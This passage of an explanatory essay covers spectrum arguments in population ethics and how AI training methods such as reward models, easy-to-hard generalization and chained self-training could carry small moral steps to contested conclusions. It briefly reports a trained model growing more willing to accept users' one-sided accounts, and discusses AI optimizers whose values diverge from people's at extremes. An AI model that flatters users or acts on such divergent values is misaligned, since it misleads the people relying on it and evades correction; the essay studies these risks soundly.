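| extremely | extremely | 72% | 50% |
| mildly | extremely | 82% | 99% |
| extremely | mildly | 62% | 1% |
| mildly | mildly | 65% | 50% |

The participants responded to intensity in the right direction, but their answers changed by only 20 percentage points, while the total view's answer changes by 98. Taken literally, the average answer in the second row implies that four or five mildly happy people make up for one person in the worst suffering imaginable. Few people would endorse that if asked directly. More likely, participants didn't work out what the scale implied, which fits Huemer's suspicion that intuition is unreliable about large quantities. The result is also a reason not to treat such answers as precise exchange rates between quality and numbers.

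Other experiments in the series tested intuitions relevant to arguments for the repugnant conclusion. Participants preferred populations with greater total welfare and populations with greater average welfare. They even thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, as the average view implies in Parfit's Hell Three. Their preference for greater total welfare grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect. Participants also thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This is evidence against Broome's belief that most non-philosophers regard adding a person as neutral, and it supports the addition step in the Mere Addition Paradox.

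Caviola and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that come close to an endpoint judgement. In Starmans and Bloom's study, the vast majority of participants preferred one person at the top of a five-point happiness scale to fifteen people at the bottom. But the bottom of the scale meant "very sad", so participants may have thought the fifteen had lives not worth living. In Spears's study, participants ranked six populations of either ten billion or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. Only 46% ranked the larger population with excellent lives above the smaller one with excellent lives. Because "many more" wasn't a specific number, the study can't show how many good lives anyone would accept in place of ten billion excellent ones.

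David Reinstein of the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, called the work by Caviola and colleagues a strong start but said it needs further study before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people think.

In *Concrete Over Abstract*, Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) studied what people do when a general principle conflicts with their judgment of a particular case, as happens at the end of a spectrum argument. They asked 543 people which principles of population ethics they endorsed, then had them judge cases that might conflict with those principles. In an earlier account of the experiment, *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour* (2022), participants who faced a conflict could give up the principle, change their verdict on the case, or leave the conflict standing. As the later title indicates, participants tended to favor their verdicts on the cases over the principles.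 Parfit did the same with the repugnant conclusion, whereas Huemer would keep the principle.

Language models have been given only general tests of moral judgement. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) covers 30 models and reports that they tend to reject harming some people to benefit others but strongly endorse impartial concern for everyone. Its researchers discarded the measurements for five of the models as too inconsistent to be informative. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models gave different weights to outcomes, rights, intentions and fairness from one scenario to the next. Temkin's Essentially Comparative View allows the same kind of shift, which can produce cyclic rankings, but neither paper tested for them.

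## How well do models generalize from easy cases to hard ones?

Developers train language models partly on questions that people have answered. This works well for easy questions, but hard ones take people longer, cost more to answer and lead to more mistakes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who have physics PhDs, or are studying for them, can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialized problems wrong, even though these have objective answers.

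Developers would like models to do well on hard questions after training only on easy ones, an ability called easy-to-hard generalization. In ethics, a developer might likewise label clear moral cases, since people agree about them, and trust the model to extend the verdicts to contested ones.

### The early optimism

Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model can get from easy data:

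(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard questions. "Easy" is the score after training on easy questions, "Hard" is the score after training on hard ones, and "Unsupervised" is the score with no training examples. To take invented numbers, a model might get 50% of college questions right without training, 60% after training on college questions and 58% after training on high-school questions. Training on the high-school questions would then recover 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the gap.

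In most of their experiments, the share was between 70% and 100%. The questions covered school and college science, trivia and arithmetic word problems. For example, prompts with two- and three-step arithmetic problems enabled a model to solve an eight-step problem. They suggested that easy examples bring out knowledge and skills the model already has. Easy data could even work better than hard data if it was cheaper to collect or had fewer wrong labels. But they warned that the benefit might shrink if the gap in difficulty was large enough.

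Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, relied on the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. Using competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, they trained an evaluator, a model that scores solutions, on levels 1 to 3 only, then used it to score another model's attempts at problems from every level. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained with these scores as a reward, solved 34.0% of 500 test problems. Using the evaluator's scores to choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem by a model with 34 billion parameters gave 52.5%. A majority vote among 256 attempts by a model of that size, trained on the same easy levels, gave at most 46.0%.

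### Ten levels of difficulty

Both studies divided questions into two or three broad groups, mostly by human standards such as school grade. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, asked instead which questions are hard for language models. They collected results from a public leaderboard for six sets of questions, each of which between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered. They then used item response theory, which test designers use to estimate how hard each exam question is and how able each student is. In the version they used, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

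1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each set into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They trained a model on one group at a time, tested it on the other nine, and compared its scores with those of the untrained version. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

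Training helped most on questions similar in difficulty to the training questions. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, a model sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, training on the easiest group improved results on neighbouring groups, but performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. Training on school science questions made almost no difference, whatever the gap. Training on grade-school arithmetic transferred moderately well in one family of models and hardly at all in the other.

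Human ideas of difficulty were a poor guide to what was difficult for models. The number of steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in grade-school arithmetic, but at −0.08 in competition mathematics. A set of questions that people find hard may therefore contain many that are easy for models, and good results on it may not show that a model can handle questions that are hard for it. Similarly, the moral cases that people find clear may not be the ones a model handles reliably.

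The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they use different measures. Easy training recovers 80% of the gain from hard training if the gains are eight points and ten, but also if they are 0.8 points and one. Kordi and colleagues reported the gains themselves. Their training groups were also small (a tenth of their smallest set is about 76 questions), so larger groups might have transferred further. Still, the small gains and outright losses on questions far from the training difficulty are a reason not to assume that easy training will carry over to much harder questions.

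If models generalize best to nearby difficulty levels, a developer might train a model on the easiest level, have it label the next one, train it on those labels, and continue upwards. Each step would be small, as in a spectrum argument. Kordi and colleagues trained on only one level at a time, so their study doesn't show whether this would work.

### How would anyone know that it had worked?

Kordi and colleagues could see where transfer failed because they had the answers to the hard questions. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what happens when nobody has those answers. Their paper is about the plan to let AI systems take over research on making later AI systems safe.

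They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Proving a mathematical result is a crisp task. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is fuzzy but still easy to judge. Other fuzzy tasks are "hard to supervise", meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

If a task is hard to supervise, developers can train a model on a related task that is easier to judge, which Bowkis and colleagues call a training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks look alike, and a model that is good at the proxy may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, the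 model has learned to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether its skill carries over to the true task, someone would have to judge its work there, which people can't do reliably.

Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence about how well models will do on tasks that people judge badly. Their reason is that people can judge writing fairly well, so the models have had useful feedback on very similar tasks.

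They see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could come to understand generalization well enough to predict when it will succeed. Or they could get better at judging the true task, for example by splitting it into parts that are easier to assess, though experts may disagree about some of the parts too. A model trained on a proxy might still do the true task perfectly, but without either kind of progress, its developers would have little reason to rely on it.

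Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give some evidence of how such failures might go unnoticed. They mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method should give correct solutions very high truth scores, wrong solutions very low scores, and contested political claims intermediate scores.

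Researchers tested several methods for reading off a language model's judgement of whether a statement is true. One was a simple classifier attached to the model's internal activity and trained only on easy statements comparing two numbers. Others used no human labels. Some methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. But with every method, arithmetic accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean that political claims contributed just as much. So the methods gave nearly as confident scores to contested political claims as to arithmetic.

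In another test, Canavan and colleagues asked whether statements from a fact-checking website were true. Nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning more accurately than by truth. Training on easy cases did better in a test on computer commands. When almost all of the available examples were safe, the classifier trained on number comparisons was the best method for spotting malicious commands. They acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic, and they didn't test methods that retrain the whole model. But they could notice the errors only because they had the correct labels, and they warn that without such labels a method may seem adequate until it fails badly.

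### Teaching a model a moral framework

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small language model to apply one of three moral frameworks to dilemmas it hadn't seen. The frameworks were utilitarian (which action produces the most good), deontological (what a person's obligations are) and virtue-based (what kind of person to be). They started with 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma within each framework and picked an action, which became the label. The researchers then kept 171 dilemmas for which the labels differed between frameworks, trained on 119 of them and tested on 50 others.

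The model earned three points for choosing the labelled action and lost one for choosing the other. It could also earn up to two points for using words typical of the framework. The test instructions didn't mention any framework. The table shows how strongly the model leaned towards each framework.

| Leaning | Before training | After utilitarian training | After deontological training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
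| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 | 0.265 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.014 | 0.657 |
| Virtue | 0.586 | 0.022 | 0.079 |

Training on the virtue framework brought no improvement, perhaps because the model already leaned that way.

The formula compares the three frameworks and can exaggerate the differences between them, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer in 96% of the dilemmas. For example, a hypothetical model that agrees with the utilitarian labels 80% of the time and with each of the others 40% of the time could score 0.965. An and Du also reported each model's best score during training. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse, so using the test results to pick its best moment makes the method seem more reliable than it is.

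Even so, the utilitarian and deontological results suggest that a model can learn a way of deciding from about a hundred examples and apply it to new cases. But the study didn't test easy-to-hard generalization. An and Du left out the clear dilemmas, on which annotators had agreed, so both the training and the test cases were contested.

The test also doesn't show whether the model's verdicts are right, only how closely they follow its assigned framework as Claude interpreted it. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will be able to. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two labels are to refuse. A utilitarian model that kills him and a deontological model that spares him both count as successes. In population ethics, the framework itself is in dispute. A model that applied total utilitarianism perfectly would endorse the repugnant conclusion, and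 Huemer and Parfit disagree about whether that would be a mistake.

### Sorting moral situations

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, found that learning from moral examples can be hard even when the task is only to classify them. They trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to name the moral concern behind a situation, such as fairness or authority, and for comparison trained it to tell whether text was positive or negative.

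In the moral tasks, the model did much better on its training examples than on new ones. It learned some of the training examples almost perfectly, so the task wasn't simply too hard for it. The researchers also compared these tasks with sorting text into positive and negative, and reduced the moral labels to two to make the comparison fair. As they increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to as many as 210,000, accuracy on new examples approached 100% for positive and negative text, but didn't improve on one set of moral situations and improved only slightly on the other.

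Their explanation is that situations which raise the same moral concern may have little else in common. Kicking a child out of his own birthday party and hiding from your mother that you smoke weed both concern authority, but the descriptions share almost nothing else. A model that relies on similarity of meaning will tend to get a new situation right only if it has seen a similar one. Disagreement among the labelers could also limit accuracy, however much data there is.

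If Liu and colleagues are right, a model that has learned from clear moral cases may judge a contested case by the clear case with the most similar description. In the pain series, each item resembles its neighbours most. But their experiment measured whether the model could name the relevant concern, and a model could recognize that a case is about fairness without knowing what is fair.

### Who writes the answer key?

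One response to the shortage of reliable labels is to have a model write its own. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes a method that searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model. Models trained on these labels matched models trained on human labels on most tasks in a benchmark of moral judgement, although utilitarian judgements remained the hardest. The benchmark measures agreement with human labels, so this result is encouraging for cases where those labels are trustworthy. But searching for coherent labels can't resolve a spectrum argument, because we can get a consistent set by giving up a step, the endpoint judgement or transitivity.

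De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded a small model for arguing well, hoping that it would also learn to judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A logic program confirmed that in each dilemma, as the researchers encoded it, a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The program couldn't determine which duty mattered more. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs, and its own choices served as the reward.

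Training made the model more consistent on ambiguous dilemmas. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it became more likely to accept a user's one-sided description of a situation. The researchers trained only one size of model, but the same pattern appeared in two variants of the experiment. The fables were the only test with a clear right answer. A developer who had tested only the ambiguous dilemmas might have concluded that the model's judgement had improved.

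Mathematics differs from ethics because we can check a hard answer after the model gives it. Sun and colleagues could compare their models' answers with known solutions, and people can check even a proof of a new theorem line by line when they could never have found it themselves. Checking an answer to a contested moral case requires a moral judgement, usually the same one that is in dispute.

Suppose a developer trains a model on step judgements about pain and then tests it on ten endpoint judgements, each about whether some torture is worse than ages of hangnail pain. One examiner thinks the torture is always worse, and another thinks the hangnails always are. If the model agrees with one examiner on nine questions, it agrees with the other on one. We can't use Hase and colleagues' formula to measure how well training on the easy cases transferred until somebody decides which examiner is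 right.

Some hard moral questions have answers that people can check. Hase and colleagues count disagreement among experts as one kind of difficulty, but only where the experts agree that there is an objective answer. Suppose two people agree that a vaccination programme should save as many lives as possible but disagree about which programme would. They can count the deaths later, so easy-to-hard training could help, and they could check whether it did. No such count would settle whether torture is worse than ages of hangnail pain. Someone who believes in objective moral truth can say that this question has a right answer too, but testing a model on it requires a way to find that answer without relying on the disputed intuitions.

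Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying hard-to-supervise tasks through research problems that were solved too recently for the model to have learned the solutions. A moral counterpart would be a question that people once disagreed about but no longer do, such as whether slavery is permissible. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before the question was settled, label the cases that were clear at the time, and see whether the model reached the later verdict. They would be making a moral judgement of their own in calling that verdict correct, but hardly anyone now disputes it.

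## What goes wrong when a system extends moral verdicts by small steps?

An AI system can move from clear moral cases to contested ones by small steps in at least three ways. It can write out a chain of reasoning and use each conclusion as a premise for the next. Its developers can ask people to compare outcomes in pairs and fit a score that gives each outcome a single number, which also ranks pairs that nobody compared. Or they can train a model on clear cases, have it label slightly harder ones, train another model on those labels, and repeat. Any of these could lead from plausible judgements about each step to a conclusion that most people reject, but the mistake carries over from step to step differently in each.

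### Chains of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose one works through the pain series, from torture at A to a hangnail at Z. When it reaches the moderate pain at M, it compares M only with L, not with the torture at A. It has already concluded that A is better than L, so once it makes the easy judgement that L is better than M, it concludes by transitivity that A is better than M. It reaches Z because it never reconsiders an earlier conclusion.

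Small errors add up over a long chain of steps, but random errors are easy to reduce. If a reasoner gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all 25 steps right only about 60% of the time (0.98^25 ≈ 0.60). If five such reasoners judged every step independently and the majority decided, the majority would be right on all 25 steps about 99.8% of the time.

The fault in a spectrum argument need not be random. Suppose one of the 25 steps is mistaken, and 95% of people make the same mistake about it. A majority vote of five people would then get that step wrong 99.9% of the time, and a larger group would be wrong even more often. People who think "better than" can run in a circle hold that no step is mistaken and that the fault lies in the inference joining them. Either way, asking more people about the steps would only increase confidence in the same answers.

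How much harm a bad chain does depends on what the system does with its conclusion. Under Anthropic's guidance, its model Claude should not act against reasoning it has completed, so that people who read the reasoning can see what actually drove the behaviour. As a result, a bad conclusion will carry over into action unless Claude rejects it while still reasoning. The guidance limits this risk because Claude should also defer heavily to Anthropic's ethical guidance, and put its own ethics first mainly where deferring would risk a flagrant moral violation that senior staff would readily recognize. A verdict that takes 25 steps to reach is unlikely to meet that description.

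When a system writes out its steps, someone who reads the conclusion that two years of torture are better than 67 million years of hangnail pain will probably object. A scalar score can imply the same conclusion without anyone writing it down.

### A score for every outcome

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training language models on people's preferences, describes the standard way to build such a score. People choose between two responses, and developers assume that each response has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

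1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

where r_i and r_j are the scores of the two items. This is the curve that Kordi and colleagues used for ability and difficulty, so equal scores give a probability of 50%. The gap between the two scores equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of preferring i divided by the probability of preferring j. Developers pick the scores that make the observed choices most likely. They call the result a reward model, and it can score responses that nobody has judged.

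Nobody has fitted a reward model to Temkin's series, but suppose one were fitted to its 25 neighbouring pairs, and that 95% of people preferred the earlier item in each pair, which is close to Temkin's own estimate. The log-odds for each pair are ln(95/5), or 2.94, so the best-fitting scores put each item 2.94 above the next, and A about 74 above Z. The model then gives odds of about 10^32 to 1 that a person will prefer two years of torture to ages of hangnail pain, although no one in the data compared the two.

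These odds are absurd even for someone like Huemer, who might accept the conclusion. The odds on each step are only 19 to 1, but the Bradley–Terry model gives the conclusion far higher odds because it assumes more than transitivity. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that chess ratings, which use the same curve, assume that strengths add up. If 95% of people prefer A to B and 95% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 99.7% will prefer A to C. But people could rank all three consistently with only 95% preferring A to C.

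The size of the gap matters because developers typically adjust a language model to favour responses with high scores while keeping it fairly close to the version they started from. This limit might cancel out an error of one or two points, but it is much less likely to cancel out an error of 74. Collecting more judgements about neighbouring pairs wouldn't help, because a million answers instead of a hundred would only measure the gap of 2.94 more precisely.

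### Adding the endpoint judgement

Now suppose that people also compare A with Z directly, and 95% of them prefer Z. If this comparison counts as much as each of the others, the best fit gives all 26 outcomes the same score, because each outcome now wins 95% of its comparisons with one outcome and 5% of its comparisons with another. The model therefore predicts an even split on each of the 26 pairs, even though 95% of people agreed on each one.

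A single comparison can cancel out 25 others because the fitting method penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Its usual measure of misfit is about 70 when the scores keep all the steps and get the endpoints wrong by 74 points, but only about 13 when every outcome gets the same score.

A developer might give the direct comparison of A with Z more or less weight. In the table below, a weight of 2 means that twice as many people made that comparison as compared each neighbouring pair. The last row shows people's actual answers.

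| Weight of the direct comparison | Predicted share preferring the earlier item at each step | Predicted share preferring torture to hangnail pain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 85.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 49% | 28% |
| 9.4 | 48% | 10% |
| People's answers | 95% | 5% |

With a weight of about 9.4, the model predicts that 90% of people will prefer Z to A, which is nearly right. But it now predicts that, at every step, only 48% will prefer a shorter, slightly more intense pain to a milder one that lasts twice as long. No weight makes both predictions right. The choice of weight determines which judgements the model gets wrong, and a developer who made that choice for an unrelated reason, such as cost, might not realize that it also settled a moral question.

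This limitation comes from using one number per outcome, so a better way of fitting the model won't remove it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, the kind of cycle that majority voting can produce. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, the probability of such a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. Any cycle counts, including one among three nearly equivalent poems, so this result doesn't imply that large datasets contain many cycles about torture.

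*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles to comparisons in which different attributes dominate, as duration and intensity seem to do in the pain series. Some methods score several attributes separately, but according to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), they still combine the scores into one number or a weighted sum to decide, so they assume transitivity too. Models that predict which of two responses people will prefer can represent a cycle. However, they are slow because ranking many responses requires comparing every pair, and developers still have to decide what to do when preferences form a cycle.

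### What if people compared every pair?

A developer might try to solve the problem by collecting judgements on all 325 pairs in the series. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports an earlier result that helps predict the outcome. The best Bradley–Terry fit ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that in effect ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

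Suppose, again for illustration, that 95% of people go by duration when two pains differ by at most 20 points of intensity, and 95% go by intensity when the difference is larger. A then beats the 20 outcomes from B to U and loses to the five from V to Z, while Z beats only five, A to E. So the fitted score still ranks torture well above hangnail pain, although nearly everyone who compared the two directly said the opposite. The fit includes that comparison, but it is one of only 15 in which most people go by intensity, against 310 in which most go by duration.

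If people instead switched to intensity whenever the difference was more than ten points, A would win against ten outcomes and Z against fifteen, so the ranking would put Z above A. The result flips when people switch at a difference of about half the length of the series. That threshold matters only because the fitted ranking depends on how many comparisons each outcome wins, and nothing about torture or hangnails makes it morally important. Adding a few more moderate pains to the series could therefore change the verdict on torture.

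Percentages also don't show how each person answered across the questions. If 95% of people give the usual answer to each of the 25 steps and to the endpoint question, then each person gives an average of 1.3 unusual answers. One unusual answer is enough to avoid a cycle, so everyone could have a consistent ranking while rejecting different steps. The same percentages could equally come from a group in which many people's judgments form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes to Qin and colleagues the result that, when people's preferences differ, pairwise comparisons can't reveal the different types of people, and researchers would need rankings of three or more options. This suggests that a developer couldn't tell which kind of group produced the data.

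What counts as a mistake depends on whether each person's judgements are consistent. If everyone's are, each person already has a way to resolve the puzzle, and the developer faces a disagreement between people. If many people make circular judgements, the developer has to decide which of those judgements to overrule.

A consistency check may not reveal the problem. *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015) describes a method that splits a set of pairwise preferences into a part that a single score can explain and a part that runs in circles. If the circular part is large, the ranking is unreliable. But when people compare only neighbours in the pain series, there are no loops, so the method would find no inconsistency. Once people also compare A with Z with equal weight, the whole dataset is circular, and a single score explains none of it. Lim distinguishes inconsistencies among items that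 rank close together from those among items that rank far apart. In the pain series, three pains from the same part of the series would look perfectly consistent.

### Models that train their successors

The remaining way to extend verdicts by steps is to let models label new cases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes an old idea of this kind in AI safety. People would align a slightly superhuman model (get it to do what they want), use it to align a slightly smarter one, and so on, rather than trying to align a vastly superhuman model directly.

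Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested a version of this method on portraits of American high-school seniors. They trained a model to classify portraits by gender using labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years, but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. When the model labelled the later photographs itself and retrained on those labels, its accuracy rose only to 77%. When it instead worked forwards through 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years between, labelling and retraining in small steps, it reached 84%.

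Kumar and colleagues also proved that the method can amplify a model's initial error. Each round can multiply the error by a constant factor, so it can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. They constructed cases in which this happens even with unlimited unlabelled data. In their worst case, a model that starts with a loss of 1% can have a loss of at least 50% after fourteen rounds. The loss is a measure of error that also counts correct answers the model is unsure about. A later paper, *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), gives an improved analysis of the same method.

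The method works on the photographs because a small change in a photograph doesn't change who is in it, whereas a small change in a moral case may change the right verdict. Hairstyles and cameras changed between 1935 and 1969, but a photograph of a girl was still a photograph of a girl. Kumar and colleagues build this into their assumptions by supposing that the examples in each category move only slightly from one round to the next, and that the share of examples in each category stays the same.

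This assumption is what people disagree about in the pain series. Pummer asks whether some duration of a given pain would be worse than two years of torture. Nearly everyone says yes for a pain just below torture. Suppose a model learns this answer, applies it to a slightly milder pain because the two are so similar, and passes the label to the next model. After 24 more rounds, the last model's answer for a hangnail is yes. Anyone who rejects that answer must think that the correct label changes from yes to no somewhere in the series. The training method can't detect the change, because in every round the new case is almost identical to the last one and the new model's answer matches the old one's.

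A chain of models can also do well, at least where right answers exist. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that passing labels through models of intermediate size worked better on chess puzzles than having a small model teach a much larger one directly. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) improved on this by training a small neural network to recognize which of the teacher's answers were likely to be right, and training each student only on those. Their first teacher had 0.6 billion parameters and solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, and each student then taught a larger one.

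| How the final model, with 14 billion parameters, learned | Test puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| directly from the smallest model, unfiltered answers | 38.1% |
| through the chain, unfiltered answers | 39.1% |
| directly from the smallest model, trusted answers | 44.1% |
| through the chain, trusted answers | 48.2% |
| from the same number of correct answers | 40.0% |

The chain with trusted answers even beat training on the official solutions. This was partly because some moves that the filter accepted but the dataset marked as wrong were good, as a chess program confirmed. The filter also favoured easier puzzles.

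But the filter had to learn from puzzles with known solutions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues note that this limits its use where there is no ground truth, and that such a filter could amplify the teacher's biases. They also cite theoretical work showing that students inherit their teachers' systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes. A filter trained on clear moral cases would learn what a correct answer to a clear case looks like. It would probably trust the step judgements about pain, since most people find each of them clear.

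*Escaping Collapse* (2025) shows why the kind of error also matters in model training. It analyses a process that repeatedly gives a model more examples of the questions it does badly on. If whoever supplies the answers gets at least a small share of them right, enough rounds can make the error arbitrarily small. This result covers labellers who are often wrong, but it doesn't help with a question on which they are always wrong. The process also needs a way to tell which questions the model still gets wrong, and people can't agree on that at a contested step.

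### Where moral views come apart

A system can have this problem without a long chain of steps, because it may learn a rule that fits the clear cases and then apply it to extreme ones. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, starting with happiness. Scandinavian countries rank happiest in surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank happiest in surveys that ask about positive emotions. We agree that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, because the millionaire has more of everything we associate with happiness. A child who learns the word from such cases may come to use it for either life satisfaction or positive emotion. Two people who learned it differently will agree about nearly everyone, and may not notice the difference until they compare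 Finland with Costa Rica.

Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who believe in strict moral rules all agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. But if they took their views to the extreme, they would recommend completely different worlds. He compares the views to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track, where it doesn't matter which train you are on, and then run to opposite sides of the map.

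The same thing can happen with two simple rules about pain. One multiplies intensity by duration, and the other ranks pains by intensity and uses duration only to break ties. Under both rules, six weeks with a broken arm are worse than a minute with a stubbed toe, and the rankings match whenever the more intense pain also lasts longer. But the rules rank A and Z in opposite order. A system trained only on cases where the rankings match could learn either rule, and its results on similar cases wouldn't reveal which.

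In this example, adding the step judgements would favour the rule that multiplies, and adding the endpoint judgement would favour the rule that puts intensity first. Alexander suspects that many of us are in a similar position, wanting to follow all the rules at once, so that when they diverge, every outcome seems wrong. One of his readers objected that if we had no settled moral view about extreme cases, we would be indifferent to them, not horrified. Another replied that an immediate feeling of horror isn't the same as a considered moral judgement.

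Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, connects Alexander's point to a worry about powerful optimizers. Two measures of value may agree closely over a limited range of options, but an AI system that searches a much larger range for the option with the highest score on one measure may find something that scores very badly on the other. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad values. If a system predicts the weather wrongly, its forecasts will soon fail, but there is no such correction for a system whose values match ours on the cases we test and differ elsewhere.

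Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive. Its defenders need to explain when and why two similar measures diverge. It may also prove too much, because people's values differ too, and the same reasoning would suggest that almost anyone's perfect world would be worthless to everyone else. He thinks many people's perfect worlds would be far better than that. The argument is also about extreme optimization, which a chatbot answering a question about a road-safety policy isn't doing.

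Some writers on AI safety describe a situation as morally underdefined if our existing judgements don't settle how we should evaluate it. This can happen in law too. When Southern states began to secede, the Constitution seemed to forbid it, but it was unclear whether the president could use force to prevent it. President Buchanan claimed he couldn't, and his successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed he could. Both could point to precedents.

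In many underdefined situations, a system's mistakes do little harm. The danger is greatest when a decision trades an enormous benefit against an enormous loss and is hard to reverse. For example, acting on the repugnant conclusion by creating a vast population with drab lives would be a disaster if we then discovered an argument against total utilitarianism that everyone had missed. Small steps can hide that a situation is underdefined, because each new case looks so much like one we have already judged.

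### Has this happened?

There are good reasons to doubt that an AI system would follow the steps to the end. The comparison of torture with a hangnail is a clear case, probably one of the clearest, and developers who collect clear moral cases have no reason to collect only comparisons between neighbours. In the constructed example, a single direct comparison, with no more weight than any other, was enough to lower the probability that people prefer torture from near certainty to about one half.

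The reward model in the example also had a separate score for each outcome, whereas a real one is a neural network that computes a score from a text, so everything else it has learned about torture affects its score for A. Before preference training, language models are trained on a large amount of text that condemns torture. Seror suggests that the similarities he found between different models' moral answers probably reflect the norms in their training texts. Those texts contain many verdicts about extreme cases and very few about whether four years of pain are worse than two years of slightly more intense pain.

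This defence is weaker for less familiar outcomes. Most people have a view about torture, but few have compared ten billion excellent lives with trillions of drab ones, and writers who discuss the question disagree. In such cases the steps may be almost all the evidence a system has. Training on endpoints also doesn't settle how a system should judge the pairs in the middle, such as torture versus a thousand years of moderate pain, where people are much less sure.

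No published experiment appears to show this failure in a deployed system, and no one seems to have trained a reward model on the steps of a spectrum argument and then checked how it ranks the endpoints. The worked example shows what follows from the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions if people judge as Temkin's audiences did. A neural network trained on the same 25 comparisons might learn that duration matters more than a slight difference in intensity, and apply this all the way to the hangnail. Or it might learn nothing general about duration and still treat torture as worse than almost anything else.

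## What could catch a bad chain of moral reasoning?

Since checking each step separately rarely exposes a bad chain, a safeguard has to cover more than the individual steps. Most possible safeguards assume some view about where the argument fails, so people who disagree about the paradox will disagree about which safeguards to use.

### Comparing the ends directly

The simplest safeguard is to compare the latest item in the chain with the first. Suppose a language model has worked through the pain series as far as M. Before going on to N, it could check whether two years of torture are better than 8,192 years of moderate pain, without relying on its earlier conclusions. This takes little extra work. The series has 25 comparisons between neighbours, and comparing A with every item from C to Z adds only 24.

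A language model's answer depends on all the text in front of it, including any steps it has already written, so the direct question should be asked in a new conversation, with the options in both orders. Developers who use a reward model can run a similar check by asking people to compare outcomes that the model ranks far apart but nobody has compared. In the example of the model fitted to 25 neighbouring pairs, one question comparing torture with hangnails would have revealed the problem.

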